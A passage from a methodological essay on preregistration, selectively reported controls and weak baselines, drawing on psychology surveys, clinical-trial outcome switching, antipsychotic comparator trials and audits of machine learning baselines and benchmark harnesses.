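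This defence works better for choosing among claims than for choosing among controls. Researchers who choose which control to report don't change the claim or its prior probability, but they do change how easily the claim could pass if it were false.

Rubin's later paper adds an argument from Karl Popper. Popper measured the severity of a test as the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge, divided by its probability given background knowledge alone. Neither probability depends on how the researcher selected the evidence. Popper guarded against easy tests by asking for evidence that would be improbable without the hypothesis, and for crucial tests, in which an accepted rival theory predicts a different result. He relied on other scientists, with different biases, to criticise tests that fell short.

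A strong control, such as a good word classifier, makes a test crucial in Popper's sense. A critic can check whether the classifier is good enough without knowing when the researchers chose it. If the researchers ran a stronger classifier and did not report it, the critic has no way to check it, but can think of it independently and run it.

Szollosi, Kellen, Navarro and colleagues object that registration does not address the main weakness of many tests. Their paper first circulated in 2019 as *Preregistration is redundant, at best*, and a later version is titled *Is preregistration worthwhile?*. They argue that how well a test can distinguish hypotheses depends on how well its statistical model matches the theory. If the match is poor, solving statistical problems such as multiple testing does little to help. For the probe, a classifier that counts isolated words is a poor model of everything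 a reader could get from the surface of a text, and registering it early does not improve it. Rubin cites Devezer and colleagues for the related point that researchers can make their test more severe by checking a statistical model's assumptions after seeing the data and then choosing a more suitable model.

Szollosi and colleagues also doubt a weaker argument, that registration nudges researchers to think harder about their theories and methods. A little evidence links registration to better planning. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 registered psychology studies with 193 related unregistered ones and found that the registered studies more often included power analyses, which estimate how much data a test needs. But the registered studies did not have a lower share of positive results, and researchers who register may already be more careful.

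Supporters of registration have conceded much of this. *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"* accepts almost all of the paper's main arguments, and agrees that in a perfect world, strong theory or full reporting to ideal Bayesian readers would be enough. It defends registration on practical grounds, because real analysts have biases and even astrophysicists need a firewall between themselves and their data. *Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019) similarly defends it as harm reduction. Neither reply rebuts Szollosi and colleagues' point about poor tests, and both argue only that a biased choice can still spoil a good test.

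### Plans that researchers can change

Rubin also objects to Mayo's account itself. Many supporters of registration allow researchers to depart from a plan for good reasons. For example, researchers may plan a Student's t-test, which assumes that two groups have equal variances, and switch to Welch's t-test if the variances differ. Over many repetitions, this procedure would use both tests, which gives a false hypothesis two ways to pass. If researchers may also make unforeseen changes, the number of ways is unknown, and so is the false-positive rate. Rubin concludes that readers can judge severity no better with a flexible plan than with no plan.

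The Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency* is equally strict about plans meant to control false positives, stating that the p-value is no longer correct once researchers depart from the plan. It requires much less detail when a plan only records a prediction. A list of controls falls mostly in the first category, since *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* describes an analysis plan as a record of how researchers produce their evidence.

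But an unknown rate may still be lower than the rate without a plan. If researchers registered three controls, ran all three and replaced one statistical test, readers can see how little freedom the change gave the researchers. Rubin reports a similar reply from Lakens, that readers can check whether the other defensible analyses change the result. The objection also doesn't apply to a deviation that adds a control to a conjunction claim, because the added control gives a false claim another way to fail.

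Economists have argued for keeping plans short. Duflo, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *In Praise of Moderation*, agree that readers with unlimited time and attention would need only public data, because they could test every result themselves. Real readers have to rely partly on the authors' analysis, which gives a plan some value. But a detailed plan takes time that researchers may need for designing the experiment, and it cannot anticipate everything that happens over several years of fieldwork. If editors discount results that weren't in the plan, researchers also have less reason to investigate unexpected findings.

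They recommend that most researchers fill in only the basic fields of the economics registry, such as the trial's aim, main outcomes and expected sample size. More detail is worthwhile when researchers could measure the same outcome in several ways, when subgroup results are important, or when someone involved has a stake in the result. They also suggest publishing the results of the plan in a short separate report, so that the main paper can leave out planned analyses and include unplanned ones.

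Many machine learning experiments take days, not years, so the argument from unpredictable fieldwork is weaker for them. The advice about where to add detail still applies. A shuffled-label control needs only a line or two of description, but a word classifier used as a baseline needs more, because researchers can build one in dozens of ways and those proposing a new method have a stake in how strong it is.

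### A reviewer requests a new control

Whether the date matters depends on how the control was chosen and reported. In the simplest case, a reviewer reads about the probe's 90% score and asks for a word classifier that nobody has run. This control is post hoc, but its result cannot have influenced the choice. If the reviewer specifies the classifier and the authors have to report its score, the probe beats the classifier 90% of the time when the claim is true and 5% of the time when it is false. The ratio is 18, the same as if the authors had registered the control before training the probe. It is still 18 if the journal publishes the paper only when the probe beats the classifier, because the ratio measures how strongly that result supports the claim.

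The control should have been chosen before its own result was known. The reviewer's letter shows that someone chose it before the authors reported a score for it, so a registry entry from before the main result would add little. But if the authors choose the classifier's settings, they can still try several versions and submit the weakest. The probe's lead over the new control would also be inflated if its 90% was the luckiest of many scores on the same prompts. To remove that inflation, the authors would have to run both on fresh prompts.

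The blog post *What Is Preregistration For?* (Neuroskeptic, 2018) describes a similar request in psychology. A paper reported five studies, but its authors had registered only the third, which they ran last and with a larger sample. Its results closely matched those of the other four. According to Lakens, the journal's editors had told the authors to run it during peer review, though Neuroskeptic did not know how Lakens had learned this. Neuroskeptic, who had long supported pre-registration, worried that this might be a misuse of it. The registered study was still a real test, assuming nobody knew its result in advance. But readers could not tell from its date whether the authors had run other studies before it and left them out.

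### Authors pick one of five controls

Suppose the authors have run five controls and report one that the probe beat. If the claim is true, the probe has a 90% chance of beating each control. If it is false, the probe is only as good as the controls and has a 5% chance of beating each by luck. If the tests are independent, the weight of the evidence depends on what the reader knows.

| What the reader knows | Probability if true | Probability if false | Ratio |
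|---|---|---|---|
| The probe beat one control chosen in advance | 90% | 5% | 18 |
| The probe beat at least one of five | almost 100% | 23% | 4.4 |
| The probe beat exactly one of five | 0.045% | 20% | 1/450 |

A reader who sees only the chosen control will assume the first row applies. The second row is correct for a reader who knows that the authors chose, from five controls, one that the probe beat, but not how many it beat in total. If the probe ties only with the strongest control and truly beats the other four, the ratio falls from 4.4 to about 1. If the authors report all five results and the probe beat only one control, the evidence is 450 to 1 against the claim, and the reader can work this out without knowing when the control was chosen.

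Both sides agree that the authors should not hide the other four controls. Rubin condemns such hiding in his example of the 100 pregnancy tests. In another example he discusses, Mayo and the statistician David Cox require a correction when a researcher runs two regressions and reports the more significant one. The two sides disagree about how readers would find out. Rubin relies on open data and materials. The jelly-bean dataset would include all 20 colours, and deleting 19 of them would be fraud. He thinks registration has no advantage there, because a fraudulent researcher could also register a study after finishing it.

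The argument from open data is weaker for machine learning. A researcher can run a word classifier on the same prompts in minutes, without collecting new data. If the classifier is missing from the released code, readers cannot tell from the dataset that anyone ran it, and many researchers would regard removing it as tidying up. Readers can use open materials to run the classifier again, which takes less work than repeating a trial, but they have to think of it first. A complete report of all five runs would be as useful as a registered plan if readers had some reason to believe it was complete. An early plan gives them a reason, because they can check the published controls against its list.

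Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that authors should disclose their runs whether or not they think selection affects the evidence. If it doesn't, disclosure does almost no harm, and if it does, hiding the selection misleads the reader. Disclosure may still put authors at a disadvantage, since reviewers may prefer a competitor who reports only the success. Because no one can count the effective number of attempts exactly, Kamitani and Shirakawa ask for an auditable record of the runs and the rule for choosing among them.

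### Authors drop a control because of a bug

Suppose a random network scores 88%, almost as high as the trained one. The authors investigate and find that their code loaded trained weights into the first layer. The 88% is therefore poor evidence of how a random network performs, and they are right to discard it whether they found the bug before or after seeing the score. Mayo and Cox argue similarly that a researcher who switches a regression to a logarithmic scale because the relation is closer to linear on that scale does not need to correct for the switch, because the reason concerns the validity of the test.

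Rubin points out that the more valid test may also be the more favourable one. An error statistician (his term for a follower of Mayo's approach) would then have to find out why the researcher chose it. The authors with the buggy network, for example, had a good reason to discard the 88% and also wanted to. Readers can check whether the bug was real by inspecting the code, without knowing the motive. If the authors report the faulty run, the fault and the corrected network's score, an early date adds nothing to that check.

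The authors' search for bugs may still have been one-sided. They are likely to look hard for a bug when a control scores 88%, and less likely to when it scores 51%, so bugs that weaken controls tend to survive. A full report cannot correct this, because it omits bugs that nobody looked for. A rule that every control gets the same checks, whatever it scores, would help. Recording the rule before the scores are known is useful here, because it shows that the authors did not write the rule to suit them. If the authors find a bug in a control, they also need to run the corrected version. If they drop the control instead, they have not ruled out the explanation it was meant to test, and should narrow their claim.

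### Choices that leave only one run

Even a complete list of runs can miss selection. Suppose researchers read the prompts their probe classified correctly and notice that many contain rare words. They then choose a text classifier that ignores rare words, run it once and report that the probe beat it. The log includes every run, but they would have chosen a different classifier if the prompts had been different. Statisticians call these alternative choices forking paths, after work by Gelman and Loken.

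Rubin replies that researchers who explain their choice also reveal the fork, and that readers can then correct for the alternative tests. This works if the researchers know why they chose that classifier and say so. But they may sincerely believe they would have chosen it whatever the probe scored, and no log could disprove that. If a plan specified the classifier before the probe's first score, the score cannot have influenced the choice, so here the date provides evidence that a full report of the runs cannot. A reviewer's request gives weaker protection, because the reviewer has also seen the main result and may choose a control in response to it, but reviewers usually have no interest in choosing one that the probe will beat.

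## Dropped conditions and changed plans in fields that keep study registries

Readers can tell that researchers dropped a control only if they can compare the paper with an earlier record of what was planned or run. Machine learning researchers rarely file such a record, so nobody can count the controls missing from their papers. Medicine and psychology have more of these records. ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry of clinical trials, opened in 2000. Psychologists have their own registries and an archive that publishes the questionnaire from every experiment it runs.

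Much of the evidence from these fields concerns outcomes. Researchers can't swap a comparison group after treating the patients, but they can measure ten outcomes and report one. The same arithmetic applies to running ten controls and reporting one.

### What psychologists admit to

*Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis* credits a survey of American psychologists, published in 2012, as the first to measure how many researchers had ever used particular questionable practices. The surveyors emailed 5,964 psychologists at major universities and received 2,155 anonymous responses, a third of them incomplete. About 28% said they had ever written a paper that failed to report all of a study's conditions, and about 65% said they had written one that failed to report all of its outcome measures.

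The surveyors also encouraged honesty by promising some respondents a larger donation to charity if their answers were more truthful. They judged truthfulness with an algorithm that compares people's answers with their predictions of everyone else's. With this incentive, 22.5% of psychologists admitted to stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted, against 15.6% without it. Admissions of dropped conditions did not change. Psychologists who had dropped conditions mostly considered it defensible, rating it 1.77 on a scale where 1 meant "possibly" and 2 meant "yes", so they may have had little reason to hide it.

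Because some people would still deny it, the surveyors estimated the true share at 42%. This is an average of three figures: the share who admitted it, respondents' guesses about their colleagues, and the share who admitted it divided by the share of offenders respondents expected to admit it. The last two depend on guesses about other people.

Admitting to a practice also doesn't mean using it habitually. When the surveyors asked 133 people at a conference how often they had used each of 25 practices, 64% of the admissions were "once or twice" and 10% were "frequently". A later Dutch survey of 6,813 academics, *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, asked only about the previous three years. The prevalence of individual practices ranged from 0.6% to 17.5%, but about half of the respondents frequently engaged in at least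 one.

### Conditions missing from published papers

*Underreporting in Psychology Experiments* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2016) compares published papers with the questionnaires used in their experiments. The questionnaires come from the archive of Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), an American programme that runs survey experiments for researchers who win a competition for space. TESS publishes the questionnaires and data whatever the researchers later write, so the comparison did not rely on the researchers' memory or honesty. It covered the 32 psychology experiments in the archive that had led to published papers.

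Of the 32 papers, 41% left out at least one experimental condition, and 72% left out at least one outcome. The questionnaires had an average of 2.5 conditions and 15.4 outcomes, while the papers reported 1.8 and 10.4. Only 8 papers reported every condition and every outcome.

Researchers may include a question without intending to test anything with it, so a questionnaire is an imperfect record of their plans. But TESS limits the number of questions, which gave researchers reason to ask only what they needed, and they knew the questionnaire would become public. Franco and colleagues argue that omissions are probably at least as common in ordinary studies, where an extra condition costs less and nobody publishes the questionnaire.

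To check whether the omissions were selective, they also took 17 of the papers with missing outcomes and ran the tests that the design implied on the unreported outcomes. The median p-value was 0.35, against 0.02 for the reported outcomes. About a quarter of the unreported tests were significant at the 5% level, compared with two-thirds of the reported ones, and the reported effects were about twice as large. The comparison covers only outcomes, so it does not establish that researchers dropped conditions because the results were weak. Some may have had a better reason, such as saving a condition for a second paper.

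The 41% is a share of papers, while the survey's 42% is the share of psychologists who have ever left out a condition, so the first figure does not confirm the second. If most of those psychologists had done so only once or twice, far fewer than 42% of papers would have a condition missing. The questionnaires therefore suggest that the practice is more routine than the survey suggests. However, the sample behind the 41% is small, and the figure's margin of error is about 17 points either way.

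Researchers can also leave a whole study unreported. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014) followed 221 studies from the same archive. Researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones, so most of the loss happened before any journal could reject a paper. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (Moniz, Druckman and Freese, 2025) examined later TESS projects, begun as open-science reforms were spreading, and found the problem had persisted. A control that researchers run as a separate study can go unreported in the same way.

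### Outcome switching

In clinical trials, researchers name a primary outcome, the one on which they will judge the treatment. Outcome switching means reporting a different one. For example, researchers testing a tremor treatment registered the severity of complications as the primary outcome and a tremor score as a secondary one. In the published paper, the primary outcome was the improvement in hand tremor after three months.

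*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 89 audits that compared papers with registry entries or other protocols, covering nearly 7,000 studies, almost all of them medical. It estimates that 29% to 37% of studies have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome, and 50% to 75% have at least one in a secondary outcome. Results varied so widely between audits that the reviewers would expect a new audit to find primary outcome discrepancies in anywhere from 10% to 68% of studies.

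The reviewers had wanted to count only undisclosed discrepancies, because a change that researchers explain in the paper is little cause for concern. They could not, since 57 of the 89 audits did not report whether the researchers had disclosed their changes. The rate of undisclosed switching could therefore be well below 29%. But some audits may have missed switches, because researchers can edit a registry entry to match the paper after the study has begun, and an auditor who reads only the latest version would see no discrepancy. Audits that used the latest version found somewhat fewer discrepancies than those that used the original, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

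Only three of the 89 audits covered psychology, with 68 studies between them. *Transparency of Outcome Reporting and Trial Registration of Randomized Controlled Trials*, an audit of 70 trials in the *Journal of Consulting and Clinical Psychology*, suggests why psychologists' plans are hard to check. Researchers had registered 39 of the trials, but only two entries were adequate for a comparison with the published outcomes. One matched its paper and the other did not. Two trials are far too few to estimate how often psychologists depart from their plans, and the other 37 entries gave readers almost no way to detect changed outcomes. The audit also cites a study by Riehm and colleagues, who found adequate entries for only three of 76 trials in four journals of psychosomatic and behavioural medicine.

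Many entries also come too late. Taylor and Gorman (2022), in *Registration and primary outcome reporting in behavioral health trials*, cite studies which found that researchers registered between a third and two-thirds of clinical trials after the trials had started. Even an early and precise entry is useful only if someone reads it. In one experiment that the 2023 review describes, sending peer reviewers information about each study's registration did not reduce the number of discrepancies.

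### Heart trials before and after registration

If registration stops researchers from picking whichever outcome worked, positive results should become rarer once registration is required. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. All of the newer trials and none of the older ones were registered before publication.

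Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 newer trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, they might have reported success in about half of the trials, which is close to the rate in the older trials.

Tougher controls do not explain the drop. The share of trials using a placebo was 60% before 2000 and 64% afterwards, and few trials in either period compared the treatment with another active drug. The drop also does not seem to come from unpublished failures, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size, and publishing more of the past failures would have lowered the older rate.

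A change in what the trials measured doesn't seem to explain the drop, which is just as large among trials that counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes. Of those trials, 7 of the 14 older ones found a benefit, and 1 of the 21 newer ones. The other trials judged the treatment by an intermediate marker, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which a drug can improve without preventing any heart attacks. Going by the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, about 16 of the older trials used such a marker, but only four of the newer ones did.

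The dates are a bigger problem for the argument. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it was entered before its results were published, even if it had started years earlier. Eighteen of the 25 newer trials were first funded before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of them must have started before anyone could register them there. Only one of those 18 found a benefit. Their researchers may still have registered before seeing any results, which would be early enough to prevent outcome switching, but the published tables do not give the registration dates. Something else that changed in the 1990s could also have caused the low success rate.

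Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. They note that ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and that NHLBI staff were directly involved in nearly 80% of the newer trials. Some of the easier discoveries may also have been made in earlier decades, but Kaplan and Irvin doubt this explanation because nearly all of the newer trials tested treatments already supported by evidence.

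### Registered reports and ordinary papers

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared all 71 psychology registered reports they could find up to November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Selective publication could produce some of this gap. A journal accepts a registered report before the results exist, so it publishes the failures too. Suppose that ordinary studies also succeed 44% of the time, with no selective analysis. Journals would still contain 96% positive results if null results were about 30 times less likely to be published than positive ones. That would be severe selection, but selective publication surely explains part of the gap. The rest could come from researchers who chose their analyses after seeing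 the data, or from a difference in the hypotheses. Psychologists who doubt an effect have good reason to choose a format that will publish their study if the effect fails to appear, while those who expect a success have less need of it.

Ordinary pre-registration, unlike a registered report, carries no promise to publish the paper. The study of 193 registered and 193 related unregistered papers discussed earlier, which excluded registered reports, found almost the same share of positive results in both groups (69% and 68%). Its researchers counted results throughout each paper, not only for the first hypothesis, so the 68% is not comparable with the 96%. The registered studies had larger samples, which should detect more real effects and could hide a drop in false positives, but adjusting for sample size did not reveal one.

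In parapsychology, by contrast, *Study preregistration* reports that results supported 16% of hypotheses in studies on the field's own registry and 46.6% in unregistered papers from the same years. The registry's staff review each plan thoroughly before accepting it, and researchers cannot withdraw it afterwards, so registration there is closer to a registered report than to an ordinary deposit. The evidence fits the view that review and guaranteed publication have more effect than a date stamp, but researchers chose whether to register, as in the other comparisons, and no one has assigned them to these formats at random.

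### Comparators chosen to lose

Even researchers who follow their plan exactly can make an unfair comparison, if the plan sets one up. In a drug trial, the protocol normally sets the rival drug and its permitted doses before any patient enrols, and those choices can give the researchers' own drug an advantage.

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. They took the abstracts of 30 trials sponsored by drug companies, masked the names and doses of the drugs, and asked two physicians to judge which drug came out better. The physicians judged the sponsor's drug better in 27 of the 30. For some pairs of drugs, the winner depended on which manufacturer had paid for the trial, so at most one of the conflicting conclusions can be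 right about which drug is better overall.

Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for possible causes, and several involved how the rival drug was dosed. By the mid-1990s, studies suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day and that higher doses only added side effects. Some competitors' trials still allowed up to 12 mg. Others set the minimum at 4 mg, so doctors could not go lower for patients with side effects. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which ruled out the more effective dose of 20 mg. Some drugs also need a gradual increase in dose, which puts them at a disadvantage in a short trial against drugs that can start at full strength.

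The choice of patients can also bias a comparison. Risperidone had been on sale for years before some competing drugs, so a trial might include patients whom risperidone had already failed to help. Few reports stated whether the researchers had excluded these patients.

Heres and colleagues describe most of these biases as subtle. They found no sign that sponsors meant to mislead, and they have no proof that any of the biases changed a result. Selective reporting could explain some of the 27 wins, since they also found abstracts that gave the sponsor's good results in detail and mentioned the bad ones briefly. A later pooled analysis of 78 studies and 13,558 participants does show that dose can decide a comparison. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* found clozapine better than risperidone at doses above 400 mg a day. Heres and colleagues had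 criticised some trials for keeping the average dose of clozapine below that level.

They suggested asking the rival manufacturer to recommend the dose of its own drug, or naming an independent expert who had chosen the dose. Machine learning researchers could similarly ask a baseline's developers how to tune it and record their answer in the plan.

### Cheap reruns

The rates in these studies do not apply to machine learning, but the same incentives exist there, and some of the obstacles to selective reporting are weaker. An extra condition in a TESS experiment used up scarce space, and an extra group in a drug trial requires more patients, but adding another text classifier may take only minutes. Researchers can easily run more controls than fit in a paper, so leaving some out becomes routine.

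Machine learning researchers can adjust a control after seeing its score. They can change a baseline's learning rate, rerun it the same afternoon and keep the lower score, whereas a drug company that wanted a rival drug to look weak would have to guess which dose would do that and then wait for the patients' results. A plan that names the baseline without its settings would not prevent such adjustments, just as a vague registry entry does not prevent outcome switching.

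Critics also benefit when experiments are inexpensive to rerun. Heres and colleagues pointed out that only repeating a trial without a suspected bias could show whether that bias had mattered. Few people can afford to repeat a drug trial at a fairer dose, but a critic of a machine learning paper can often retune the baseline.

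## Audits of baselines in published machine learning work

Machine learning papers seldom come with a registered plan, but they do report baseline scores that other people can check. An auditor can look up how a baseline did in other papers, rerun it with better settings, or build a simpler one that the researchers left out. Auditors have found weak baselines in a large share of the papers they checked, but it is much harder to establish how the baselines came to be weak.

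### Missing baselines

In *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) reviewed 121 NIPS 2017 papers proposing supervised learning methods. Only 55% compared the new method with the state of the art, and 9% compared it with an uninformed baseline such as guessing. Just 3% formally tested whether the method's lead could be due to chance. Leaving out the guessing baseline often does little harm, since readers know that guessing among ten equally common classes scores 10%. Leaving out the best existing method is more serious, though some of the other 45% used a reasonable substitute.

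McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed attempts to use machine learning to solve equations for fluid motion. Of the 76 articles in which researchers claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. However, the sample contains only claimed successes, and a weak baseline makes success more likely. Suppose that half of all researchers use a weak baseline and beat it 90% of the time, while the other half use a strong one and beat it 25% of the time. Weak baselines would then appear in 78% of the successful papers. The 79% figure therefore applies to published claims of success, and may overstate how often researchers choose a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim also found evidence that negative results in the field often go unreported, which would similarly raise the share of weak baselines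 among published papers.

Papers sometimes omit the baseline that tests their main idea. Graph learning concerns items and the links between them, such as papers and their citations. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network that sees each item's description but none of the links, serves the same purpose here as the word classifier does for the harmfulness probe. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed graph learning papers. In 57.3% of the papers that used an older dataset called Cornell, the best published MLP score beats every link-based method in the paper. The comparison includes MLP scores from any date, so some researchers could not have known the score that beats theirs, but they could have run an MLP themselves.

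Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, found a similar gap in 28 studies of feature selection (choosing a subset of the input variables before training a model). The obvious control is to keep all the variables, but only six of the studies reported it. Based on the figures Ebiele and colleagues list for those six, the new methods beat all their rivals on an average of 85% of datasets and beat the full set of variables on 74%. The full set therefore seems to have been harder to beat than the rival methods, though six studies are too few to be sure.

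### Baselines below their published scores

For each baseline that researchers did include, Ritzert also checked whether another paper had already published a significantly better score for the same method on the same dataset. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one baseline had such a score.

To measure how much this matters, Ritzert calculated what share of the baseline's distance to the best method disappears when the better score replaces the paper's own. Suppose a paper reports 70% for a baseline, another paper had already reported 76%, and the best method on that dataset scores 80%. The distance shrinks from ten points to four, so the severity is

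|70 − 76| / |70 − 80| = 0.6.

In 38.5% of cases, the severity was at least one half. That share was 26.2% on citation datasets and 75.0% on the Long Range Graph Benchmark. On one dataset in that benchmark, the best method is a graph convolutional network, a simple early design. Its score in the paper that introduced the benchmark was much too low. An earlier retest, which Ritzert co-wrote, showed that low scores like this had made newer transformer models look like a bigger advance than they were.

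The 67.1% is a share of papers, so it depends on how many baselines each paper has. Of the individual results that Ritzert could compare, 16.8% had a significantly better score in an earlier paper. If each result independently had that chance, a paper with only six comparable results would have a 67% chance of including at least one with a significantly better earlier score.

Some of the 16.8% must also be false alarms. Ritzert did not correct for multiple tests, and where neither paper gave a standard deviation, any difference counted as significant. A popular baseline may have many published scores, and the highest is probably partly luck. Ritzert also matched methods mostly by name, so a better score may belong to a larger version of the baseline. On the other hand, the extraction software probably missed some of the better scores. In a check of ten papers, 99.2% of the results it recorded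 were correct, but it found only 63.9% of those it should have found. The severity figures are harder to dismiss, because small lucky differences would rarely close half the distance to the best method unless the baseline was already close to it.

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, in which researchers reward a language model for its outputs to improve its reasoning. The baseline in such a study is the same model before training. In most of the seven papers, the baseline scored well below the figures that the developers of Qwen, a family of open models, had published for it. In several, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when properly tested.

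A low starting score can make training look more useful than it is. Suppose a model can solve 65% of a set of problems but scores only 50% because it often writes its answers in a form the scoring program does not recognise. Training that teaches it only to format its answers would raise its score to 65%, and the researchers would report a 15-point gain in reasoning. To rule this out, they need to test the untrained model with a prompt that specifies the format. Chandak and colleagues argue that better prompts and sampling settings could have produced the gains reported in the papers they examined without any training. This might also help explain why some researchers in this area saw gains from random rewards, which ought to work as a negative control. Chandak and colleagues chose papers that had attracted attention online, so their results do not show how common the problem is across the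 field.

### Unequal tuning

A baseline can lose because researchers spent less effort tuning its settings. Suppose that the true accuracy of a randomly chosen setting follows the same normal distribution for two methods, with a standard deviation of two points. On average, the best of five settings will be about 2.3 points above the mean, and the best of 50 about 4.5 points. A researcher who tries 50 settings for the new method and five for the baseline will therefore report a lead of about 2.2 points on average.

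Unlike a lucky random seed, the chosen settings really are better and will still be better on fresh data. Another laboratory that copies the settings from the paper will find the same lead, which will disappear only if someone gives the baseline another 45 tries.

Readers usually cannot tell how many settings researchers tried for each method, and the researchers may not know either. Gundersen and colleagues cite a study that found researchers had tuned about 45% of these settings by hand in work presented at two leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. They also point out that researchers with large computing budgets can search far more widely, which sometimes makes a meaningful comparison impossible.

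This dispute has often concerned tabular data, such as patient records. Ebiele and colleagues describe a 2022 study that compared specialised deep networks with tree-based models, which combine many simple decision rules, on the same datasets as the papers that had introduced the networks. The tree-based models performed better. They also train much faster, so training time is a poor excuse for not tuning them.

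Ebiele and colleagues also criticise a 2024 paper that favoured a deep learning method over two tree-based ones, because its researchers searched a smaller range of settings for the trees than an earlier benchmark had. This is weaker evidence because the 2024 paper used trees to choose variables for a neural network, while the earlier benchmark used them to make predictions, so both results can be right. Ebiele and colleagues also did not rerun the comparison with the wider range to see whether the result changed.

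### How win rates fall as comparisons are added

For each study they examined, Ebiele and colleagues calculated a win rate, the share of datasets on which a new method beat every baseline. The average win rate was 78%. It fell from 100% in studies published before 2010 to 68.5% in those from the 2020s, while the average number of baselines rose from 2.6 to 7.7 and the average number of datasets from 3.4 to 11.0. The numbers of baselines, datasets and new methods in each study together accounted for a third of the variation in win rates (R² = 0.33).

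Part of this fall is arithmetic. If a new method and its k baselines are all equally good, the new method comes first on 1/(k + 1) of the datasets, which is half with one baseline and one in twelve with eleven. The study with the most baselines had eleven, and its win rate of 33% was the lowest in the sample but still four times the rate expected from an equally good method. A low win rate against many baselines can therefore be a stronger result than a high one against two.

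Adding datasets should not affect the win rate in this way, because a method that wins on 70% of datasets should win on about 70% of them whether researchers test it on three or thirty. Yet the win rate was more closely related to the number of datasets than to the number of baselines. Researchers may have tested their methods on many datasets and reported only the few that went well, which Ebiele and colleagues warn could happen. But the numbers of datasets and baselines grew over the same decades, and new methods also faced stronger rivals by then. With win rates for only 25 of the 28 studies, the regression cannot separate these explanations.

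The 78% is probably too high for the field as a whole. When a study reported several configurations, Ebiele and colleagues recorded the one with the highest win rate. They also favoured methods that later researchers often used as baselines, and those methods are likely to be the successful ones.

### Simple baselines built afterwards

Auditors can build the missing baseline themselves instead of searching for better published scores. This used to take an expert's time for every paper, but Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, used a language model instead. They took 36 prediction tasks from articles that had introduced deep learning methods in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals since 2024. For each task, Claude Opus 5 wrote a script that trained a model on the article's data. The script could run for up to 30 minutes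 on an ordinary processor and could not use pretrained models. The researchers repeated this five times per task and took the median score.

They measured each script by how much of the deep model's advantage it recovered:

(script − trivial) / (deep model − trivial),

where "trivial" is the score of a rule such as always predicting the most common class. If the trivial rule scores 50%, the deep model 90% and the script 88%, the script has recovered 38 of 40 points, or 95%. Across the 36 tasks, the median was 95.5%, and on 12 tasks the scripts matched or beat the deep model.

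Ellington and colleagues chose the tasks without using any baseline results, so they did not just collect cases where the deep model was weak. Several details make the result less striking. "Simple" is a loose description, because 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used neural network software. The main figures leave out another 23 attempts that produced no score. Counting them as zero lowers the mean from 85.7% to 79.6% but leaves the median unchanged. For most tasks, the instructions also included the deep model's published score, which gave Claude a target, though it could not see the test answers. On six tasks, the scripts recovered less than half of the advantage.

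The study compared simple baselines with the deep model in each article, not with the baselines the article already reported. A task therefore counted the same whether or not the original researchers had reported a simple baseline that did nearly as well as the deep model. The study shows that strong simple baselines were often possible, but not how many articles lacked them.

Ellington and colleagues also tested whether a larger budget would strengthen the baselines, using nine tasks, four of them from the main 36. Replacing the single script with up to five hours of repeated improvement raised the mean from 0.88 to 0.96. Nine tasks are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.16 after correction), and Claude could see published scores in the longer runs but not in the single attempts. If the gain is real, even the single-script baselines were under-tuned.

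### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A comparison of two correct scores can mislead if the scores come from different test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. A language model plays them through a harness, the software that passes it each position and controls what it remembers from one move to the next. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's newest model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same minimal interface. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning between moves and condensing long histories.

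According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the widely shared comparison was Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Comparing the two on that harness reduces Astra's lead from 92 percentage points to 55, which is still very large.

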